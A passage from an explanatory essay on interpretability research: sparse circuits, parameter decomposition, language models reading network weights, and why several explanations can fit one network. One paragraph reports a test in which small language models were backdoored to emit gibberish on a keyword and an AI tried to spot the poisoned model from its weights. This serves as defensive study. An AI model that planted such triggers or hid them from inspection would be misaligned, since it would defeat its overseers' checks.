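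For example, on the text `print("hi there`, with simplified numbers, the head's score for each position is 5 times the detector's output. Each position's share of the head's attention is proportional to e raised to its score.

| Token | `print` | `("` | `hi` | `there` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Type of mark | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Share taken by the head | under 0.01 | 0.98 | under 0.01 | under 0.01 |

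The head's output is 0.98 × 1 = 0.98, which is positive, so the model closes with a double mark. If the string had opened with a single mark, the type would be −1 and the output −0.98.

The two neurons and the head's two channels have 41 connections to the rest of the model, and this circuit uses 9 of them. Gao and colleagues therefore hope that somebody could work out such a circuit without knowing the task in advance. They are less hopeful about a circuit that decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two, because its six channels have 283 connections.

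The bracket circuit did lead to a good prediction, though. It estimates how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over the whole text. One open bracket among 5 tokens gives an average of 0.2, and so do two open brackets among 10 tokens. The model should therefore mistake a long nested list for a flat one. The complete, unpruned model did make this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. (The bracket program that Huang and colleagues extracted avoids the problem by dividing by the share of the start marker.)

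Gao and colleagues found that a circuit could do its task with everything else in the model fixed at average values, and that removing the circuit severely damaged performance. These results are better evidence that the model uses the circuit than the pruning itself. But *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, replicated their main results and presented evidence that the pruned circuits don't match what the models compute. Gao and colleagues also accept that replacing values with their averages is an imperfect test, and earlier work on GPT-2's circuit for names had shown that the choice of replacement values matters a lot.

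### What a single weight is for

As Olah noted, a single weight is hard to interpret by itself. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) asked when a given weight matters, which is an easier question. They set one weight to zero, found the places in a text where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short Python function to describe those places. In one case, the places clustered around words such as "called" and "shouted".

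To test a description, they restored the weight only where the described function applied, and then only where it didn't. Suppose the function applies at speech verbs, and removing the weight raises the loss by 10 units. The description passes if restoring the weight at speech verbs undoes at least 7.5 of those units and restoring it everywhere else undoes at most 2.5.

| Model | Nonzero weights with a description that held up on new text |
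|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 15% |
| Sparse model trained on simple stories | 9.6% |
| Dense model trained on the same stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary small language model | 0.4% |

Sparse training helps, but even in the best model about 85% of the nonzero weights had no description that passed. Some of these weights have too little effect to measure reliably. Among the weights with large effects in the sparse models, about a quarter had a description that passed.

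### A compiler with readable output

Sparse training is a bit like asking a compiler for a debug build, which leaves out many of the rearrangements that make a program fast but hard to follow. But sparse training adds far more computation than a debug build does. Gao and colleagues say that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. For a model of a given size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Making the model wider improves this trade-off, but the researchers have not managed to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao describes having to train a special model as a downside that the researchers accept to get clean circuits.

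A debug build helps people understand the optimized build because both come from the same source code. But a sparse network and a dense one share only their training text and general design, and the experiments on modular addition showed that a modest change in design can lead to a different algorithm.

Gao and colleagues therefore trained a sparse model together with "bridges" that translate activations between it and a dense model, in both directions, at every layer. They trained the combination to match the dense model's output even when the calculation switched from one model to the other partway through. They then gave both models a string with a double quotation mark and changed the sparse model's signal for the type of mark to "single". When they translated this change into the dense model, its probability of closing with a single mark rose steeply. A similar edit, meant to make the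 dense model end a line with a colon, had a weaker effect.

These results suggest that the dense model also represents the type of mark, and that the bridge can locate this representation. They don't show that the dense model computes the type with two neurons and one head, because a bridge could translate between two models that compute the same values in different ways. Gao and colleagues call the work preliminary. They don't expect sparse models to match the best dense ones, but suggest training bridged models on narrow, important behaviours such as deception.

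### Splitting the weights of an ordinary model

Parameter decomposition avoids retraining the network and looks for a better way to divide the weights it already has. It writes each weight matrix W as a sum of simple pieces:

W ≈ u_1 v_1ᵀ + u_2 v_2ᵀ + … + u_C v_Cᵀ.

Each piece measures how far the incoming activations point in the direction v, and writes that amount of u to the output, rather like an instruction that reads one value and writes another. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) gives three requirements. The pieces should add up to the original weights, the network should need as few of them as possible on any one input, and each should be simple. The first requirement is far from enough by itself. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) points out that pieces can add up to the original weights and still have nothing to do with how the network works.

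The toy network that stored five features in two activations shows why the second requirement helps. Its matrix has two rows, one per activation, and five columns, one per feature.

| Way of dividing the matrix | Pieces | Needed if only feature 1 is present | Needed if only feature 2 is present |
|---|---|---|---|
| By row | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| By column | 5 | 1 | 1 |

Dividing by column produces more pieces but needs only one for each feature that is present, so the five features meet the second requirement better than the two muddled activations do. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) reports that decomposition methods have recovered the known mechanisms of toy models, including models with superposition.

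The second requirement is not enough in another toy model, which packs 64 small circuits into layers of 21 neurons, with only one circuit active at a time. The circuits come in groups of eight that share a starting or finishing neuron, so the pieces for a group can merge into one piece of the same simple form. The network still needs only one piece per input, but that piece now contains eight circuits. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore added a penalty that grows slightly faster than the number of times a piece is needed, so that eight rarely needed pieces have a smaller total penalty than one piece needed eight times as often.

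### Removing pieces in the worst way

Their method trains a second network to give each piece an importance g between 0 and 1 at every position in the text. It then multiplies each piece by some number between g and 1. A piece with an importance of 1 must stay as it is, while the method can weaken or remove a piece with an importance of 0. Training minimises a weighted sum of five terms:

error under the worst multipliers + error under random multipliers + total importance + penalty for frequent use + whatever the pieces leave out.

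Testing the worst multipliers matters because pieces can cancel out. Suppose one piece adds 3 to a score and another subtracts 3. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, so a test that removes all the supposedly unimportant pieces together would miss their effects. An adversarial search would remove just one and shift the score by 3. In their announcement of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the researchers say their experience with the adversarial search casts some doubt on circuits that other methods have found.

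Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They divided 24 matrices into 38,912 pieces. About 10,000 of these were useful, and an average of about 205 were needed at each position. Many pieces in the attention layers span several heads. Two of them, for instance, together detect "it" followed by a form of "to be". This supports the view that single heads are often the wrong unit of analysis.

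All the pieces together gave a loss of 2.72, compared with 2.71 for the original model. With only the important pieces, the loss was between 2.94 and 3.02, depending on the cut-off. The original model reached that range after only about 8% to 12% of its training, so the pieces left out contain much of what it learned later. The explanation withstood a brief search for damaging multipliers but failed badly against a longer one. Bushnaq and colleagues say complete resistance to such searches may not be desirable, but the failure means that some "unimportant" pieces matter in combination.

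The researchers now consider the approach more or less ready for larger models, according to a narration of their announcement by LessWrong (Curated & Popular) (2026). In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) worked on Qwen-3-8B, which has about 8 billion parameters, but decomposed only one of its matrices. They tied each piece to a feature in the activations, much like one a sparse autoencoder would find, and trained the pieces to reproduce that matrix's output rather than the whole model's.

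Cao and colleagues also compared the two methods on one matrix of Gemma-2-2B. They gave a language model five texts, four in which one piece was active and one in which a different piece was, and asked it to pick the odd one out. It was right 62% of the time with Cao and colleagues' method and 20% of the time, no better than guessing, with Bushnaq and colleagues' method. Cao and colleagues were testing a rival to their own method, but the result suggests that the original method needs changes before it will work on larger models. The original method also may not separate circuits well when a model uses them on every token, as a comment on *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* acknowledges.

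### Reading weights without running the network

Parameter decomposition breaks a network's weights into pieces, but it finds those pieces by running the network on text, so the result may depend on which text the researchers chose. Strict static analysis would use the weights alone. In November 2026, researchers at MIT reported that GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI, could analyse small networks this way. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another's brains*, the model recognised from the weights that one network had learned to play Pong.

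*Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with networks for four games. Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 each named the right game in all 12 attempts, but did no better than chance when the researchers shuffled the weights.

Much of this information is in the first layer. The networks take a 10-by-10 board as input, and each input value has its own weights. If nothing ever appears on a square, training leaves that square's weights near their small starting values. The larger weights therefore form a map of where things appear, and a person can see Breakout's paddle along the bottom of a simple plot of the weights.

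To see whether Astra could do more than read this map, Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three games that weren't in the original experiment. In Whac-A-Mole, Astra found all nine holes and named the game, but wrongly concluded that the player caught moles by stepping on them, when the player has to choose the action that normally does nothing. In another game, Astra missed that a spaceship was firing the obstacles the player had to avoid.

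*Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (Ahmed, 2026) reports a stricter test with image classifiers. Claude Opus 5.5 received about 125,000 weights as plain text, with no software tools and no names for the images or classes.

| What the network had learned to classify | Network's accuracy | Opus's answer | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, a well-known set of vehicle and animal photos | 82% | CIFAR-10 | 90% |
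| Japanese characters | 98% | Handwritten digits | 80% |
| Fast food | 55% | CIFAR-10 | 45% |
| Satellite images | 99.6% | Animal photos | 70% |

Ahmed then renumbered the outputs of the CIFAR-10 network, which changes nothing about how it works. Opus still grouped the four vehicle outputs together, so it had read something real in the last layer. But it named the classes as though they were in their usual order, apparently from memory, and misidentified every pair it interpreted. With the satellite images, it correctly linked a "dark green" feature to one output, but called that output "frog" when it stood for trees.

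Opus said it had read the first and last layers closely and only sampled the middle. The student who solved Jane Street's puzzle also found the last two layers easy to read, then got lost in the rest. Ahmed tested only one model, and on most networks only once, and notes that any reader may be unable to follow so many weights without a calculator.

*WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) allowed numerical software but still prohibited running the network. On ten reading tasks, which included finding induction heads in a transformer, GPT-6.1-sol averaged 0.93 out of 1 and Opus 5.5 averaged 0.74. The Claude models did no better than chance at telling whether a network lacked a skill or had it but was blocked from using it. *Weight Oracles* (2026) instead trained language models to read weights. According to Ahmed, these models simulated small transformers with up to 99% accuracy,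 with ordinary code doing part of the calculation. But simulating a network shows only that a model can follow the network's instructions, as a processor does, not that it can explain them.

### Weights that came from a plan

Static reading worked much better on networks that language models had written. Astra wrote the weights of a network that plays Breakout, and only 815 of its 20,486 weights were nonzero. Goworek and colleagues asked Astra and Opus to translate the network into Python without running it. Both Python programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 positions tested. *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (2026) found similar sparsity in transformers that a language model had written for language tasks. In the 21 it rebuilt, 99% of the parameters were exactly zero.

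These networks, like Tracr's, are easy to decompile because somebody had a program in mind first. Recognising handwritten digits has no obvious program, and when Goworek and colleagues asked Astra to write a network for that task, it averaged only 50% accuracy. Comparing each image with the average picture of each digit gives 82%, and ordinary training gives 97%.

The researchers also tried static reading as a safety check. They trained small language models to write gibberish whenever they saw a certain keyword, then gave Astra the weights of one such model and of a clean one. When the poisoned examples were part of the training from the start, Astra picked the right model in all 10 runs. It had noticed that some rarely used tokens had changed during training and mistook them for the trigger. When the researchers instead added the poisoned examples in a short extra round of training, Astra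 was right in 7 of 10 runs, which could easily be luck. It never found the keyword, and it mostly concluded that the model had learned to stop writing too early.

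## One small network, many explanations: when a network runs a program

Goworek and colleagues could tell that Astra had misread the poisoned model because they had planted the trigger. With an ordinary trained network, researchers have to rely on tests such as faithfulness and activation patching. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) applied these tests to networks small enough to search exhaustively, and found that the tests almost never left only one explanation.

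### Every circuit in a tiny network

Méloux and colleagues trained networks to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Their main example has two hidden layers with three neurons each.

They tried every possible selection of neurons and connections, ran each selection as a network of its own, and found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to describe each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR. This requires a cut-off for each neuron, so that activations above it count as 1 and the rest as 0. A description was valid if every neuron's value followed from the values of the neurons before it. The 85 circuits had 45,543 valid descriptions, an average of about 536 per circuit.

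Some researchers work in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for its variables in the activations. Méloux and colleagues tested this approach with two algorithms for computing XOR. They looked for groups of neurons whose activations, when patched from one run into another, had exactly the effect the algorithm predicts. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

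Adding neurons raised the median number of gate descriptions from 38 in networks with two neurons per hidden layer to 910,000 in networks with five, and no network had just one. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates. That is mildly encouraging for language models, which do many things at once. But in a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) looked for alternative circuits in ordinary language models by testing every subset of a small group of neurons. Alternative circuits were common when the model had low confidence in its answer and less common when it had high confidence.

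The counts in the XOR networks exaggerate the disagreement. Méloux and colleagues list all 24 descriptions of one circuit. In one, a neuron computes "P or Q", and in another it computes just "P", where P means "the inputs are not both 1" and Q means "both inputs are 0". P is true whenever Q is, so the two descriptions always give the neuron the same value. If we treat descriptions as the same when they agree about every neuron on all four inputs, the 24 reduce to six.

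The differences between those six are real. One neuron in the first layer has high activation when both inputs are 0, lower when one is 1, and lowest when both are 1. It means "not both" if the cut-off is low and "neither" if the cut-off is high. Either label works as long as the other neuron in that layer gets the opposite one.

### Two algorithms in five neurons

A network can also pass intervention tests for two different algorithms. Consider one whose first layer computes

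p = ReLU(x1 − x2), q = ReLU(x2 − x1), r = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1).

The second layer computes u = ReLU(p + q + r) and w = ReLU(r), and the output is u − w.

| Inputs | p | q | r | u | w | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A researcher who studies the first layer sees that p means "only the first input is on" and q means "only the second is on", so the algorithm seems to be "p or q". One who studies the second layer sees that u means "at least one input is on" and w means "both are on", so the algorithm seems to be "u and not w".

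Patching supports both accounts. If we run the network on 0 and 0 and copy in the value of p from a run on 1 and 0, the output becomes 1, as "p or q" predicts. If we run it on 1 and 0 and copy in w from a run on 1 and 1, the output becomes 0, as "u and not w" predicts. Every other patch of p, q, u or w also gives the predicted answer, as long as we count any positive output as 1.

The two accounts are easy to combine here because we can see the whole network. The first layer sorts the inputs into cases and the second layer regroups them. Both researchers have found something true, but neither has found the network's only algorithm.

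### Matching interventions

This kind of test is based on a theory called causal abstraction. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes the theory as a foundation for mechanistic interpretability, and *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) uses it to define what it takes for any system to run an algorithm.

The definition needs two translations. One, τ, turns a state of the network into values of the algorithm's variables. The other, ω, turns a change to the network into a change to the algorithm. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if, for every permitted change i,

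τ(network run with change i) = algorithm run with change ω(i).

In other words, changing the network and then translating the result gives the same values as translating the change and then running the algorithm. For "u and not w", τ maps u to "at least one" and w to "both", and ignores p, q and r. In practice, researchers patch activations between many pairs of inputs and report how often the network's answer matches the algorithm's prediction.

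Since a variable may not have its own set of neurons, researchers usually rewrite the activations in new coordinates, swap some of those coordinates between runs, and convert the result back. Geiger and colleagues give the example of a network whose task was to detect when two pairs of objects either both matched or both didn't. Researchers found no set of neurons that represented "the first pair matches", but they found the variable after rotating the activations.

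A rotation is a mild change of coordinates, and nothing in the definition rules out much stranger ones.

### A map that does the work

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that a network matches every algorithm for its task if researchers may use any reversible map to new coordinates, however complicated. The proof applies when the network solves the task, each layer keeps enough information to tell any two inputs apart, suitable activations in each layer can produce any output, and the algorithm's steps fit into the network's layers. Large networks probably come close to meeting these conditions.

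This happens because a patch combines some coordinates from one run with the rest from another. If the coordinates are complicated enough, no real input produces that combination, so the map can convert it back into any activations, including ones that make the network give the algorithm's answer. The map is then, in effect, a lookup table that already contains the right answers.

Sutter and colleagues showed that this can happen in practice. They tested Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters on the task of supplying "Mary" or "John". Their algorithm checks whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA and picks the answer accordingly. With a small neural network as the map, they got a perfect match even for models with random weights, which cannot do the task, so a perfect match on this test may not be evidence of what a model has learned.

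Linear maps, by contrast, came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model, and their scores during training roughly followed the model's own performance. The complicated maps also failed on names that weren't in their own training data, which suggests that they had partly memorised their answers.

### Does a rock run a program?

Philosophers had a similar dispute decades earlier. Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that every ordinary physical object runs every finite-state automaton, at least if the automaton has no input or output. John Searle made a similar claim about any program and any sufficiently complex object. *A Behavioural Foundation for Natural Computing and a Programmability Test* (2013) quotes both.

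Suppose a program goes through the states A, B, A, B. A rock lying in the sun is never in exactly the same physical state twice, so its states at four successive moments, s1, s2, s3 and s4, are all different. If we define A as "s1 or s3" and B as "s2 or s4", the rock has also gone through A, B, A, B.

This works only because we chose the definitions after seeing what the rock did. David Chalmers replied that the system would also have to respond correctly if it had received different inputs, which *Testing the Machine Consciousness Hypothesis* (2025) calls counterfactual support. If a different input would have sent the program from A to C, it would also have to send the rock to whatever state represents C. Chalmers also required a computation's variables to correspond to separate parts of the system, with matching causal relations between them. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*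 (2025) notes that some philosophers answered that one can define states freely enough to satisfy the counterfactual conditions as well.

Causal abstraction formalizes the conditions that Chalmers described. Yet Geiger and colleagues point out that the 2025 theorem is an even stronger version of Putnam's argument, because the matches it constructs satisfy causal and counterfactual conditions. The theorem applies only to systems that already solve the task, so it doesn't cover rocks. But interpretability researchers usually know already that the network solves the task and want to find out how, which the test can't determine when the maps are unrestricted.

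### Allowing only simple maps

The obvious remedy is to allow only simple maps, such as linear ones, because the next layer's neurons can directly use any weighted sum of activations. For a compiled program, the processor's manual settles which maps to allow by specifying how instructions read numbers from memory, and an engineer who needed an elaborate decoding scheme to find a variable would suspect that the scheme was wrong.

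However, linear maps can also produce false matches, as *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows. Suppose a language model makes verbs agree in number with their subjects. We add a neuron that is 1 for female subjects and −1 for male ones, and connect its output to nothing, so the model behaves as before. A researcher can choose a coordinate that mixes this neuron with the direction for singular and plural verbs. Swapping that coordinate between a sentence about a man and one about a woman can change the verb from "is" to "are", as if the model used plural verbs for women.

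A real model doesn't need the extra neuron, because it already has directions that distinguish men from women. Sutter and colleagues produced this effect in Pythia-1b, a model with about a billion parameters, using maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. They call the result a parasite feature. It resembles the illusion Makelov, Lange and Nanda described, but it doesn't require an idle pathway, because the model can normally use both directions for unrelated purposes.

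Some parasite features are more plausible than one that makes verbs plural for women. One hypothesis in a standard benchmark is that a model adds two-digit numbers by the school method, with a variable for the carried 1. Adding 27 + 64 involves a carry and gives 91. If we patch in "no carry" from 18 + 11, the answer should change to 81. Rotations had failed to find such a variable in Llama 3.1 8B, but Sutter and colleagues got the predicted changes with slightly more flexible maps.

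They then removed the two directions that the map used, and the model's accuracy on sums fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. They could also use the same carry signal to change the answers by amounts other than 10. They acknowledge that other parts of the model may have compensated for the removal, but a model that relied on a carried 1 in those directions should have lost more accuracy. Goodfire's account, in which the same model adds numbers on circles, has no carried 1 either.

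Sutter and colleagues also found a way to recognise some parasite features. They moved activations around the two-dimensional space that the map had found and recorded how the output changed. For a genuine feature, whether the subject is singular or plural, sentences of each kind were already in the region that produces the matching verb form. For the false carry, sums with and without a carry were separated along one direction, but the answer changed along a perpendicular one.

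### Checking every step

A wrong explanation of a network is more likely to pass a test that checks only the network's final answers. In *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025) propose checking each step as well. They borrow the idea from abstract interpretation, a form of static analysis.

For each step of the network, the researcher provides one function that reads the explanation's variables from the activations and another that turns variables back into activations. The explanation then has to pass four tests on nearly all of a sample of inputs:

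| | One step at a time | All steps so far |
|---|---|---|
| Compare variables | The explanation's step predicts the variables after that step | The explanation, run from the input, predicts the variables at that point |
| Replace part of the network | Using the explanation's step leaves the answer unchanged | Using all the explanation's steps so far leaves the answer unchanged |

The tests in the last column matter because errors can build up. If each of ten steps is wrong on a different 1% of inputs, the whole explanation could be wrong on 10%. According to Palumbo and colleagues, Nanda and colleagues' evidence for their account of modular addition resembled the one-step tests but did not include the cumulative ones.

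The four tests rule out many bad explanations, but more than one explanation can still pass them. Both accounts of the five-neuron XOR network pass all four without error. The "u and not w" account passes from the first layer onwards because "at least one" is already available there as p + q + r, and "both" as r. Palumbo and colleagues say that the tests may not be sufficient in every case.

### The shortest faithful description

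Another proposal is to choose the simplest explanation that is faithful enough. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, measure simplicity by the length of a description. Part of the description covers the network's components and how they are connected, and a computer can estimate the length of this part. The rest relates those components to concepts a person understands, and its length depends on the person.

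The XOR network shows why the choice of language matters. Written in terms of the inputs, the two accounts are

(x1 and not x2) or (x2 and not x1)

(x1 or x2) and not (x1 and x2).

If "and", "or" and "not" each count as one operation, the upper formula has five and the lower one has four. If the language treats "and not" as a single operation, both have three. A programmer could also write `x1 != x2`, which is shorter than either but describes no intermediate steps.

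Counting the map's length as part of the explanation would rule out most lookup tables, which are the most artificial matches. It helps less when two explanations are close in length because, as Méloux and colleagues say, it would be odd to reject an entirely different explanation for needing one more node.

### Comparing networks without naming the program

Sun and Toneva avoid choosing between descriptions. They treat two explanations as equivalent if every network that fits one also fits the other. To find out whether two models share an explanation, they alter the parts of each model that don't matter for the task, then check whether a model's activations resemble those of its own altered versions more than those of the other model. If there is no consistent difference, the two models probably work the same way.

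On the task with Mary and John, pairs of GPT-2 models had an average score of 0.73, pairs of Pythia models averaged 0.92, and pairs with one model from each family averaged 0.13. This agrees with earlier studies, which found different circuits in the two families. If a large Pythia model works like a small one, researchers can study the small one instead.

Networks of the same type can differ too. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) examined 30 recurrent networks that had learned to track whether a sequence contains an odd number of 1s. All were perfectly accurate, but the smallest set of units that carried the running answer had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen, and four in one.

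Sun and Toneva's method doesn't identify the program that two models share. It also requires knowing which parts of a model are irrelevant. For the language models, Sun and Toneva took this information from published circuits. If several circuits would have passed the usual tests, choosing a different one might have changed the scores.

### Which differences matter

Some explanations differ only because they answer different questions. The vision scientist David Marr distinguished three levels of explanation. The computational level covers what a system computes and why, the algorithmic level covers the steps and representations it uses, and the implementation level covers the physical parts that carry them out. For the XOR network, "it tells whether the inputs differ" belongs to the computational level, "at least one but not both" to the algorithmic level, and a table of activations to the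 implementation level. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) points out that a complete trace of a run is always available at the implementation level but is usually too long to be a good explanation. Explanations at different levels can all be true, so the dispute about uniqueness concerns explanations at the same level.

Even at one level, some differences are harmless, like those between source texts that compile to the same instructions. The difference between the descriptions "P or Q" and "P" is nearly as harmless, since it shows up only in a case that no input produces. But a patch could create that case, so the difference would matter to anyone predicting the effects of patches.

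Joshi and colleagues recommend that researchers state which explanations they cannot distinguish with their evidence, instead of presenting one as the only possibility. Which explanations they can distinguish depends on the experiments available. In the paper's example, a magnetised iron filing and an ordinary one look and weigh the same, and can be told apart only with a magnet.

Where a variable is stored matters more, especially to anyone who wants to edit a model, because the model may still use another copy of the variable after one copy is changed.

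Differences between explanations are most serious when the explanations agree on every tested input but predict different behaviour elsewhere. For zeros and ones, "only the first input is on" means the same as "the first input is greater than the second". But suppose the XOR network receives 3 and 1. Then p is 2, q is 0 and r is 3, so u is 5, w is 3 and the output is 2. "At least one is on but not both" predicts 0, if any positive number counts as on. "One input is greater than the other" correctly predicts a positive output, so this one new input is enough to show that it is the better guide to the network.

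Geiger and colleagues put most weight on this kind of test. They accept that a system runs any algorithm that matches it causally, even through a strange map, but they don't think every such match is a good explanation. Suppose a child can tell whether a pair of shapes and a pair of faces show the same relation. If the child has learned a general method, that method should also work for a pair of arrows. An explanation of a neural network should likewise help predict what the network will do with unfamiliar inputs or after further training.

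Méloux and colleagues discuss the more relaxed view that several explanations can be acceptable if each is useful for its purpose. Physicists use both Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics, which describe motion in terms of different quantities but make the same predictions. Two explanations of a network that made the same predictions for every input and every edit would be just as easy to accept. Researchers have rarely tested explanations of language models that widely, but there is some evidence that the right variables help predict behavior in new cases. Geiger and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Huang and others in which causal variables found with linear maps helped predict how models would answer unfamiliar versions of a task. One version asked whether a price fell between two numbers, but gave the price in Turkish lira instead of Canadian dollars.
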